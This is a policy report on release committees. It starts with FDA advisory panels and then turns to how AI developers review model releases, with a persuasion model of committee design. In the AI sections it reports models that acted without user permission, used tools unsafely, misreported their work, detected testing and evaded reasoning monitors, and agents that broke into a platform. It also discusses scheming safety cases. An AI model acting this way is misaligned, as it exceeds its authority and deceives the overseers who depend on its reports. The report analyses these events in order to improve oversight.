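Before August 2007, members voted aloud in seating order and gave their reasons as they voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the member who had to go first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

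The FDA worried that later voters would copy earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that F is 0.5, each member's signal is right 80% of the time, and members only want their own votes to be right. If the first two vote for release, a third member with an unfavourable signal should still think release is right with probability 80% and vote for it. Every later member is in the same position, so a unanimous vote of fifteen could rest on two signals. The majority would be right about 94% of the time, compared with more than 99% if all fifteen voted by their own signals.

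Committee members who vote in sequence may follow earlier votes, which economists call herding. The FDA cited research on herding when it switched its advisory committees to simultaneous voting on 1 August 2007. Members now vote by pressing electronic buttons, and they say how they voted and why only after the vote closes.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord 2021) uses the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how common herding had been. It covers 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. Since other things could have changed too, Newham and Midjord built a model in which some members rely only on their own signals and others also consider the votes cast before theirs. The model uses the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree when they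 cannot copy one another, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how much they copied.

They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only 9% of votes differed from what the member would have chosen alone, because members who considered earlier votes usually saw no reason to change their minds. Even so, in simulations with F at 0.5, this amount of herding raises the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to consider earlier votes (55% compared with 38%).

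Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of members' information. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that a member's signal is wrong only 20% of the time, which they infer largely from how often members agree. But members who read the same briefing documents can agree because they share a mistake. If so, their signals are less accurate than estimated, and extra votes add less information than the model implies.

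Chan and Markou argue that the new procedure also changed the discussion. Members who can no longer hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to ask for those colleagues' views beforehand. Chan and Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. They used the variety of meanings in the words people spoke to measure how widely each discussion ranged. After the switch, discussions ranged more widely, members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions addressed to a named member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

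In their analysis, the wider discussions account for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the new procedure is no longer statistically significant. This does not rule out herding, because a more complicated drug would lead to both a wider discussion and a more divided vote, even if neither caused the other.

They also checked what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest safety warning.

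| Later problem | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued for safety or lack of benefit | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Received a stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so greater caution does not explain the improvement. But later drugs had also been on the market for less time, and after adjusting for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings is statistically significant. The figures also leave out false holds, because a drug that never reaches the market has no safety record there.

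All committees switched on the same day, so neither study has a comparison group that kept the old procedure. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around that time. Chan and Markou got similar results on unanimity and discussion when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, which makes slower trends a less likely explanation.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a smaller study, examined divided votes on one medical device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members who voted later were more often in the minority, whereas herding would make them more likely to join the majority. But the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most common. Members who spoke later were also more often in the minority when the panel voted simultaneously, so speaking order may matter as well as voting order.

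### Do financial ties predict votes?

Some committee members have worked for the company whose product they assess, or own its shares. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, describes a study of 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004 by Lurie and colleagues at the advocacy group Public Citizen. The study found only a weak relationship between some kinds of ties and how members voted, and excluding members with ties would not have changed any outcomes. Public Citizen still recommended that members with large conflicts of interest step aside.

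A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. It found a clearer pattern by separating members who had ties only to the company from those who also had ties to its competitors. Its odds ratios compare each group's odds of a favourable vote with those of members without ties. The last column converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that a member without ties votes in favour 60% of the time.

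| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Favourable votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 69% |
| On an advisory board only for the company | 4.97 | 88% |

These results fit the idea that a company can win votes with favours. A member who also works for the company's competitors has less to gain from pleasing any one of them. But the study cannot show that the ties caused the votes. Companies may choose advisers who already believe in their approach, and an adviser may know something about the drug that other members do not. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that industry ties may go together with relevant expertise. Chan and Markou also found that discussions ranged more widely when members had larger declared conflicts of interest.

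In Newham and Midjord's data, members whom the FDA had allowed to take part despite a conflict of interest were about 8 percentage points more likely than other members to vote in favour under simultaneous voting, but no more likely under sequential voting. Visible votes might have restrained them, but the evidence is statistically weak, and the FDA was also allowing fewer conflicts by the time it changed the procedure.

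A modest effect on individual votes would rarely change the result. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that about 13% of members had a conflict at the median meeting, or roughly two in a committee of fifteen. If both had ties only to the company and were each 10 percentage points more likely to vote in favour, they would add 0.2 votes in favour on average. This is consistent with Lurie and colleagues' finding about outcomes and with a later paper that Gaffney (2015) describes in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*.

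Companies can also influence a meeting through people who do not vote. Prasad and a co-author cite a study of 771 public speakers at meetings from 2001 to 2004, of whom at least 284 had a financial conflict of interest. In a study of cancer drug meetings from 2009 to 2014, 31 of 103 speakers reported ties to the company seeking approval. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a meeting at which many speakers who supported a drug had received money from its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, or represented groups in a coalition campaigning for the drug. It is unclear how much such speakers change votes.

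Members who represent patients or consumers may have similar ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, say that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientific members' conflicts of interest. In Newham and Midjord's regressions, patient representatives were about 5 percentage points more likely than other members to vote in favour, and consumer representatives were about 9 points less likely.

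### The FDA as a second presenter

In most of the models, committee members hear from only one expert, but at an FDA meeting, staff who have reviewed the company's application can point out results that the company has played down. In the earlier example of withheld evidence, the expert hid 8 unfavourable results, and 40 of 100 products were false releases. A second presenter with the same evidence would reveal those 8, cutting false releases to 32.

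The other 32 bad products would still get through, because neither presenter has evidence about them. A second presenter can reveal what a company leaves out only if someone ran the trial. To catch these products, the FDA would have to influence which trials the company runs.

Committee members' votes tend to follow the FDA's review. Newham and Midjord scored each review as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. Compared with a neutral review, members were about 18 percentage points more likely to vote in favour after a favourable review and 14 points less likely after an unfavourable one. This difference is larger than the one between members with and without ties to the company. But the correlation does not show that the reviews persuaded members, because reviewers and members both respond to how good the drug is.

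A second presenter is useful only if it is independent of the first. In 2020, the FDA and the company Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the committee meeting on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The American consumer group CSPI (2024) told the FDA that the two presentations should be independent. It cited a congressional investigation that found the FDA had worked closely with Biogen for months before the meeting and had given the company draft text from its own review. The committee resisted the joint presentation and voted almost unanimously against the drug, which the FDA approved anyway. One case is not enough to estimate how often committees would resist.

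### What the record cannot show about committee size

FDA committees ranged from 3 to 26 members in the meetings that Midjord and colleagues studied, partly because regular members often cancel. Newham and Midjord's later regressions cast doubt on the earlier finding that members of larger committees vote for approval less often. These regressions use more data, take account of the FDA's review, the type of question and other differences, and show no significant relationship between committee size and favourable votes. Ten extra members are associated with a fall of only about 0.4 percentage points in the rate of favourable votes.

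Neither analysis tests Ghosh and colleagues' prediction that companies choose different evidence for committees of different sizes. In their model, the number of members matters only up to five, while most FDA committees are much larger. Companies also plan their main trials long before they know who will attend, so the final size of the committee can hardly affect which trials they run. It could affect how they present the results, but the transcripts don't show what a company left out. A test would need committees of one, three and five members whose size the company knew in advance, and access to all the evidence the company could have shown them.

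## Who reviews and decides releases at AI developers

AI developers in the United States decide for themselves whether to release a model, whereas drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug. As Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice accept similar requirements. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, including the rules on who reviews the evidence.

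At all five companies in the table, employees prepare most of the safety evidence for their own company's releases. The table shows the review arrangements in frameworks the companies published in 2025, starting with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). "Not published" means the framework does not give a number.

| Developer and date of framework | Who reviews the evidence | Number of reviewers | Who decides |
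|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Not published | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2 | The same two people |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | One or more internal councils | Not published | The council responsible for the model |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Not published | A leadership team |
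| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not published | The same executives or delegates |

None of the five frameworks describes a vote with a required majority. In each, the final decision rests with people inside the company.

The Responsible Scaling Officer was the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's 2025 policy. The officer and the chief executive shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The policy did not require either body's approval for a release. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and, Gallagher reports, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

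### How OpenAI reviews a model

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each danger, it defines a High level of capability, which would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical level, which could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The review has five steps.

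1. Staff run automated tests for which OpenAI has set the threshold scores in advance. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical level. It can also ask for deeper testing.
3. If the model has reached one of these levels, staff write a Safeguards Report. This covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
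4. The group recommends release, further tests of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards and different conditions of release. It has to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the decision.

The chief executive or the same delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the chief executive can reappoint them. If members disagree, the chair decides for the group. Under the framework, the chief executive can also act without the group, and the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a release or delay one by withholding its advice.

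The group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. The framework provides for outside testing of a model only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

OpenAI has since reorganised the staff who do this work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the company had placed all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that in August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other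 groups.

The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every release covered by the framework, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The looser wording could mean that some releases now skip the group. It could also reflect the larger number of decisions the post covers, since OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

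Reviews before internal use address a gap that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had pointed out. The paper argued that companies would use their most capable models internally first and that such use appeared to be ungoverned. It recommended that each company set up a board to oversee decisions about internal use.

### The board committee that can delay a release

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above OpenAI's management. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI announced in 2024 that this would become an independent committee with four members, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

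The committee and the full board can together delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns, The Decoder reported at the time. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can also review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. These powers are much stronger than those of the Safety Advisory Group.

But the committee gets much of its information from the people it oversees, because company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Its right to demand reports helps only if members know what to ask for. At an FDA advisory meeting, by contrast, the agency's staff present their own review alongside the company's.

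OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. Under it, another board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, oversees these risks for the EU. The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or hold back the model. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is too high, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

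### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released one model that it had placed at its highest level of cyber risk and shelved the planned successor.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

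The 2025 framework did not yet set a safeguards standard for Critical models, and it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had written one. In August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI therefore set its requirements for Critical models while preparing to release the first one.

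Before Astra's release, American officials reviewed it under a voluntary scheme that can give them access to a model for up to 30 days. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* notes that the White House has not published the scheme's terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the officials saw or whether they could have asked for a delay.

The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved it after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the main findings from that report:

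- The model sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user for permission.
- It used external tools when doing so was unsafe.
- It did not always report accurately what it had and had not done.

GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original report did not name them. One improvement was that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. Jain says in Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work.

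These accounts show that OpenAI's safety team found the problems and that the team's head explained the outcome to the press. It is unclear from them who presented the results to whom, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board committee heard the case, or who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, the group should have received the Capabilities Report on GPT-6.1 and judged whether the model had reached the High or Critical level in any category. If it had, staff would also have had to show that the model was unlikely to cause severe harm of its own accord, and signs of deception would have counted against it.

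The decision shows that internal tests can stop a planned release even at an awkward time, in this case the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But this case was easier than most for several reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both more dangerous and a worse product, so the people who wanted to sell it also had a reason to wait. The company was under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. It also had other new products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 series the week before and expected to release more soon.

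Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes extensively from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement.

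According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released instead, also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one aspect of reporting. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not named the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse or said what score would have been good enough.

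### Pressure on the people who prepare the evidence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has described how such a policy can affect the evidence. Under the original policy, a finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes him as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky adds that he does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

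His account is useful because he helped write the rules, although he gave it while explaining why Anthropic had weakened them. Version 3.0 may relieve some of the pressure, because a finding of dangerous capability no longer commits the company to a pause, but this also makes such a finding less of an obstacle to release. OpenAI's recent reports are consistent with this. The company has openly placed models at the Critical level, which has led to extra safeguards and some paused work but has not prevented their release.

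Companies can also reduce the pressure by reading their rules narrowly. Gallagher's article describes three disputes from 2025 and 2026, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, in February 2026. Critics said that this level also required safeguards against the model acting harmfully of its own accord. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to measure.
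- Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode in the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material improvement, but the company first said that the evaluations of the older model applied. It later said it had carried out additional ones.
- Elon Musk's company xAI set a rule in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and said that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

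OpenAI's framework gives some support to both sides of the first dispute. Its safeguards for High cyber capability include protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use, with no exception for models with little autonomy. But the accompanying risk description mentions long-range autonomy. No outside body could settle the question before the release. The xAI case shows that people can dispute which models a rule covers even when the rule sets an exact number.

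Employees who prepare evidence may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. One had helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Another had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

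In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their concerns to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, among others. They write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. They deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's rules at the time. This is only their side of the dispute, but if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the two bodies that oversee releases will hear less from the people who know most about the models.

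### Outsiders who examine a safety case

Outside experts can sometimes check a developer's argument with little help from the developer. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

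DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm in secret only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation. It also argued that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning clearly and releasing its tests, but found serious gaps.

The safety case did not define severe harm. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found little evidence for this.

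The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital case is weaker because its losses fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were accidents, so they show that ordinary checks can miss a dangerous change, but not how often those checks would miss deliberate sabotage.

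The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They also noted that developers work to give models some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument. A safety case of this kind can therefore stop being valid as models improve, and the reviewers recommended that developers say when that would happen.

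METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with more involvement from the company. This access lets reviewers ask questions that a published document doesn't answer, but it also makes them depend on the company's cooperation.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

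| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they may talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI decides what to provide based on the needs of each assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

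An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, under terms that leave OpenAI some control over what they contain. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

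These terms make it harder for the company to hide a bad result without leaving a trace. But they cover access and publication, not release decisions, and the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor who finds a serious problem can tell the public, perhaps after the model is in use.

The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, goes beyond outside testing. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Of the five developers in the first table, all but Microsoft signed it. OpenAI already had a board committee and counts its new assessments towards its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

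Gallagher argues that an auditor will achieve little if companies keep writing the standards. Her example is Anthropic, which published a separate and much thinner framework to comply with SB 53. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic followed that document, even though it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

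She would prefer an arrangement like the one for financial accounts, in which an independent body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. But the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is right to leave them open. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a middle course in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

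## What the models imply for AI release committees

No published study appears to have tested these economic models on a committee at an AI developer, so this section applies them by reasoning alone. The closest work addresses related questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) works out how many approvals to require when the voters are AI agents whose mistakes are correlated, and gives safety reviews as an example of where strict rules are appropriate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) asks how a developer should release an AI model that has passed the safety threshold but could still help attackers, a question that arises after the committee has decided.

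### How far the assumptions hold

In most of the economic models, the expert always wants release. That assumption fits an AI developer's product team better than the safety staff who prepare most of the evidence. Safety staff may want to stop some releases, and an expert who agrees with the committee about some unsafe AI models can credibly warn it about them. But safety staff still work for a company that earns money from releases.

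Developers are only partly bound to report what they find. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies commit them to test whether an AI model is approaching dangerous levels of capability. The staff who run a required test may still decide how much effort to put into drawing out the AI model's capabilities, which version to test and which additional results to include. Suppose a test passes an unsafe AI model 10% of the time. If staff can run it five times independently and show only the best result, the AI model passes 41% of the time. The committee can allow for this if it knows about all five runs, but not if it thinks there was only one.

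Developers also choose most of their own tests, as the sender does in Bayesian persuasion. The theory probably exaggerates the power this gives them, because real developers choose from a few imperfect tests and cannot design one that passes exactly the share of unsafe AI models they want.

It is harder to say how much members know independently of the expert. An engineer may have used the AI model for weeks, while a board member may know only what management has said. Colleagues at one company also share methods and habits of thought, so their private signals may be wrong in the same cases.

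Members of release committees presumably talk before they decide, and none of the five company frameworks from 2025 describes a formal vote. Results that depend on members voting without discussion, such as Ghosh and colleagues' limit of five members, therefore apply less directly to these committees.

Some of these bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, only advise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for its rules on making release decisions, but 0% for having a dedicated risk committee at management level. Suppose a chief executive has a release bar of 0.5 and initially thinks a model is safe with probability 0.8. A recommendation to hold should change the executive's mind only if the group is right more than 80% of the time. If the group is known for holding back safe models, its recommendation carries even less weight. Wong and colleagues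 study the opposite case, in which the decision-maker is harder to persuade than the advisers.

### Raising the bar or adding members

This example uses numbers invented for this report and a simplified version of Ghosh and colleagues' model, in which products are either safe or unsafe. Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI models are safe, so F is 0.8. Five members vote by majority, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The expert can design any test but must report the result.

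F is higher than p, so at a release bar of 0.5 the expert presents no evidence and a committee of any size releases all 200 unsafe AI models.

A bar of 0.95 means that a false release is 19 times as bad as a false hold. Without evidence, members would now hold everything, because even a favourable signal raises the probability only to 90%. The expert therefore has to run an informative test. To persuade a member with an unfavourable signal, 97.8% of the AI models that pass must be safe. The test can pass the 800 safe ones and only 18 unsafe ones, so false releases fall from 20% to 1.8% of all cases. In general,

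share of false releases = F × (1 − bar)/bar × (1 − p)/p,

unless this is more than 1 − F, in which case the expert shows nothing and the committee releases everything. The table gives the number of unsafe AI models that a committee of five releases out of 1,000 cases. Adding more members would not change any of these numbers.

| Release bar | Members have no information of their own | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
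|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 86 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 42 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

*The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) also finds that an audience that is harder to persuade gets more information, using a model in which the expert does not know how demanding each member is. Under a condition on how much members vary, the expert reveals more if release needs more votes. The expert reveals less if the committee grows but the number of votes needed stays the same, since it becomes easier to find enough lenient members. Going from two votes out of three to three out of five increases both the committee's size and the number of votes needed, so the expert could reveal more or less.

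Committee size matters more if members honestly share their signals before voting. With a bar of 0.95 and p = 0.7, the expert then has to persuade the group even when most or all of the members' signals are unfavourable. Three members who share their signals would release about 3 unsafe AI models instead of 18. Five would also release about 3, and they would hold back about 2 safe ones.

Committee size also matters when the expert cannot produce evidence strong enough to override members' own signals. Suppose the only available test passes all 800 safe AI models and 40 of the 200 unsafe ones. After a pass, a member with an unfavourable signal puts the chance of safety at 90%, below the bar for release, so members vote by their signals. A single member would release 560 safe models and 12 unsafe ones. Five members would release 670 safe and 7 unsafe, and fifteen would release 760 safe and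 2 unsafe. Larger committees are therefore most useful when the tests are mediocre and members have separate information.

### Experts who persuade themselves

Evidence can be biased towards release even when nobody intends to mislead the committee. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning influenced by a goal. This need not do harm if the goal is an accurate answer, but developers who write a safety case for their own model may instead be trying to show that it is safe.

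For example, testers who expect an AI model to be bad at hacking might choose tasks that are unlikely to bring out its real ability, then take its failure as confirmation. In a checklist for catching such mistakes, Barrett and colleagues ask developers whether they have looked for evidence against their claim and whether similar tests have missed abilities before.

A committee may find it harder to allow for an expert's self-deception than for deliberate bias. In the Bayesian persuasion model, members know how the expert's test works, but testers who have fooled themselves cannot tell the committee how lenient their test is. Suppose members with a bar of 0.95 believe that the test passes 18 of the 200 unsafe AI models, when it passes 60. They will release all 60. If they knew the true number, they would vote by their own signals, and a committee of five would release about 10 of the 60. It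 would also hold back 130 of the 800 safe models.

It is unclear how common such bias is. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of one language model, to estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold up. The panel gave a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure. But it gave seven of the eight objections between 62% and 73%, so it may not be good at telling strong objections from weak ones.

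### Changes a developer could make

**Fixing the tests in advance.** An expert who only needs to meet the committee's bar for approval has no reason to offer the most accurate test. If one test passes 5 unsafe AI models and another passes 18, the expert in the example will choose the second. A committee that picks the tests beforehand can insist on the first and stop the expert from repeating tests until one gives a favorable result.

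The disadvantage of fixing the list of tests in advance is that a new AI model may have abilities nobody thought to test for. The committee may also not know about better tests the developer could run. It could partly address this by setting a minimum list that the committee can extend but the expert cannot shorten.

A reviewer who can read the full test records and try out the AI model gives the committee information that the expert did not select. If this information raised members' precision from 0.7 to 0.9, unsafe releases in the example would fall from 18 to 5.

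Reviewers can find weaknesses even without such access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that the model would lack the necessary stealth in real use.

Their review took three months, and they recognise that developers under commercial pressure would want a faster one. Access to raw evidence also creates security risks. They suggest that a developer with confidential evidence should at least say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

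A reviewer who briefs every member can become another shared source of error. Kawamura and Vlaseros found that people followed a shared source of information too readily, even when it was honest. The committee might decide better if some members examined the raw evidence before hearing the reviewer's conclusions.

**Appointing someone to argue for a hold.** Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team writing a safety case face opponents whose job is to find flaws in it. They compare this to a court, where a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue one side. The team first looks for weaknesses in its own work, for example by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues outside the team then challenge it, followed by people outside the company. The team revises the case after each round.

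Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system as evidence that outsiders help. The review discovered a risk of accidental launch, and someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy. They wrote three opposing arguments, one of which was that testing a product is not enough without evidence of how the organisation running it works.

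But an expert who can design the test may cancel out the benefit of having an opponent. Suppose the opponent finds conclusive proof of danger in half of the unsafe AI models that pass. If the test still passed 18 unsafe models, the committee would release only 9. But the expert can design a test that passes 36, so that the opponent catches 18 and the committee releases the other 18, as many as before. Members accept this because a model in which the opponent finds nothing is just as likely to be safe as one that passed the stricter test without an opponent. An opponent is therefore more useful if the committee also sets the tests.

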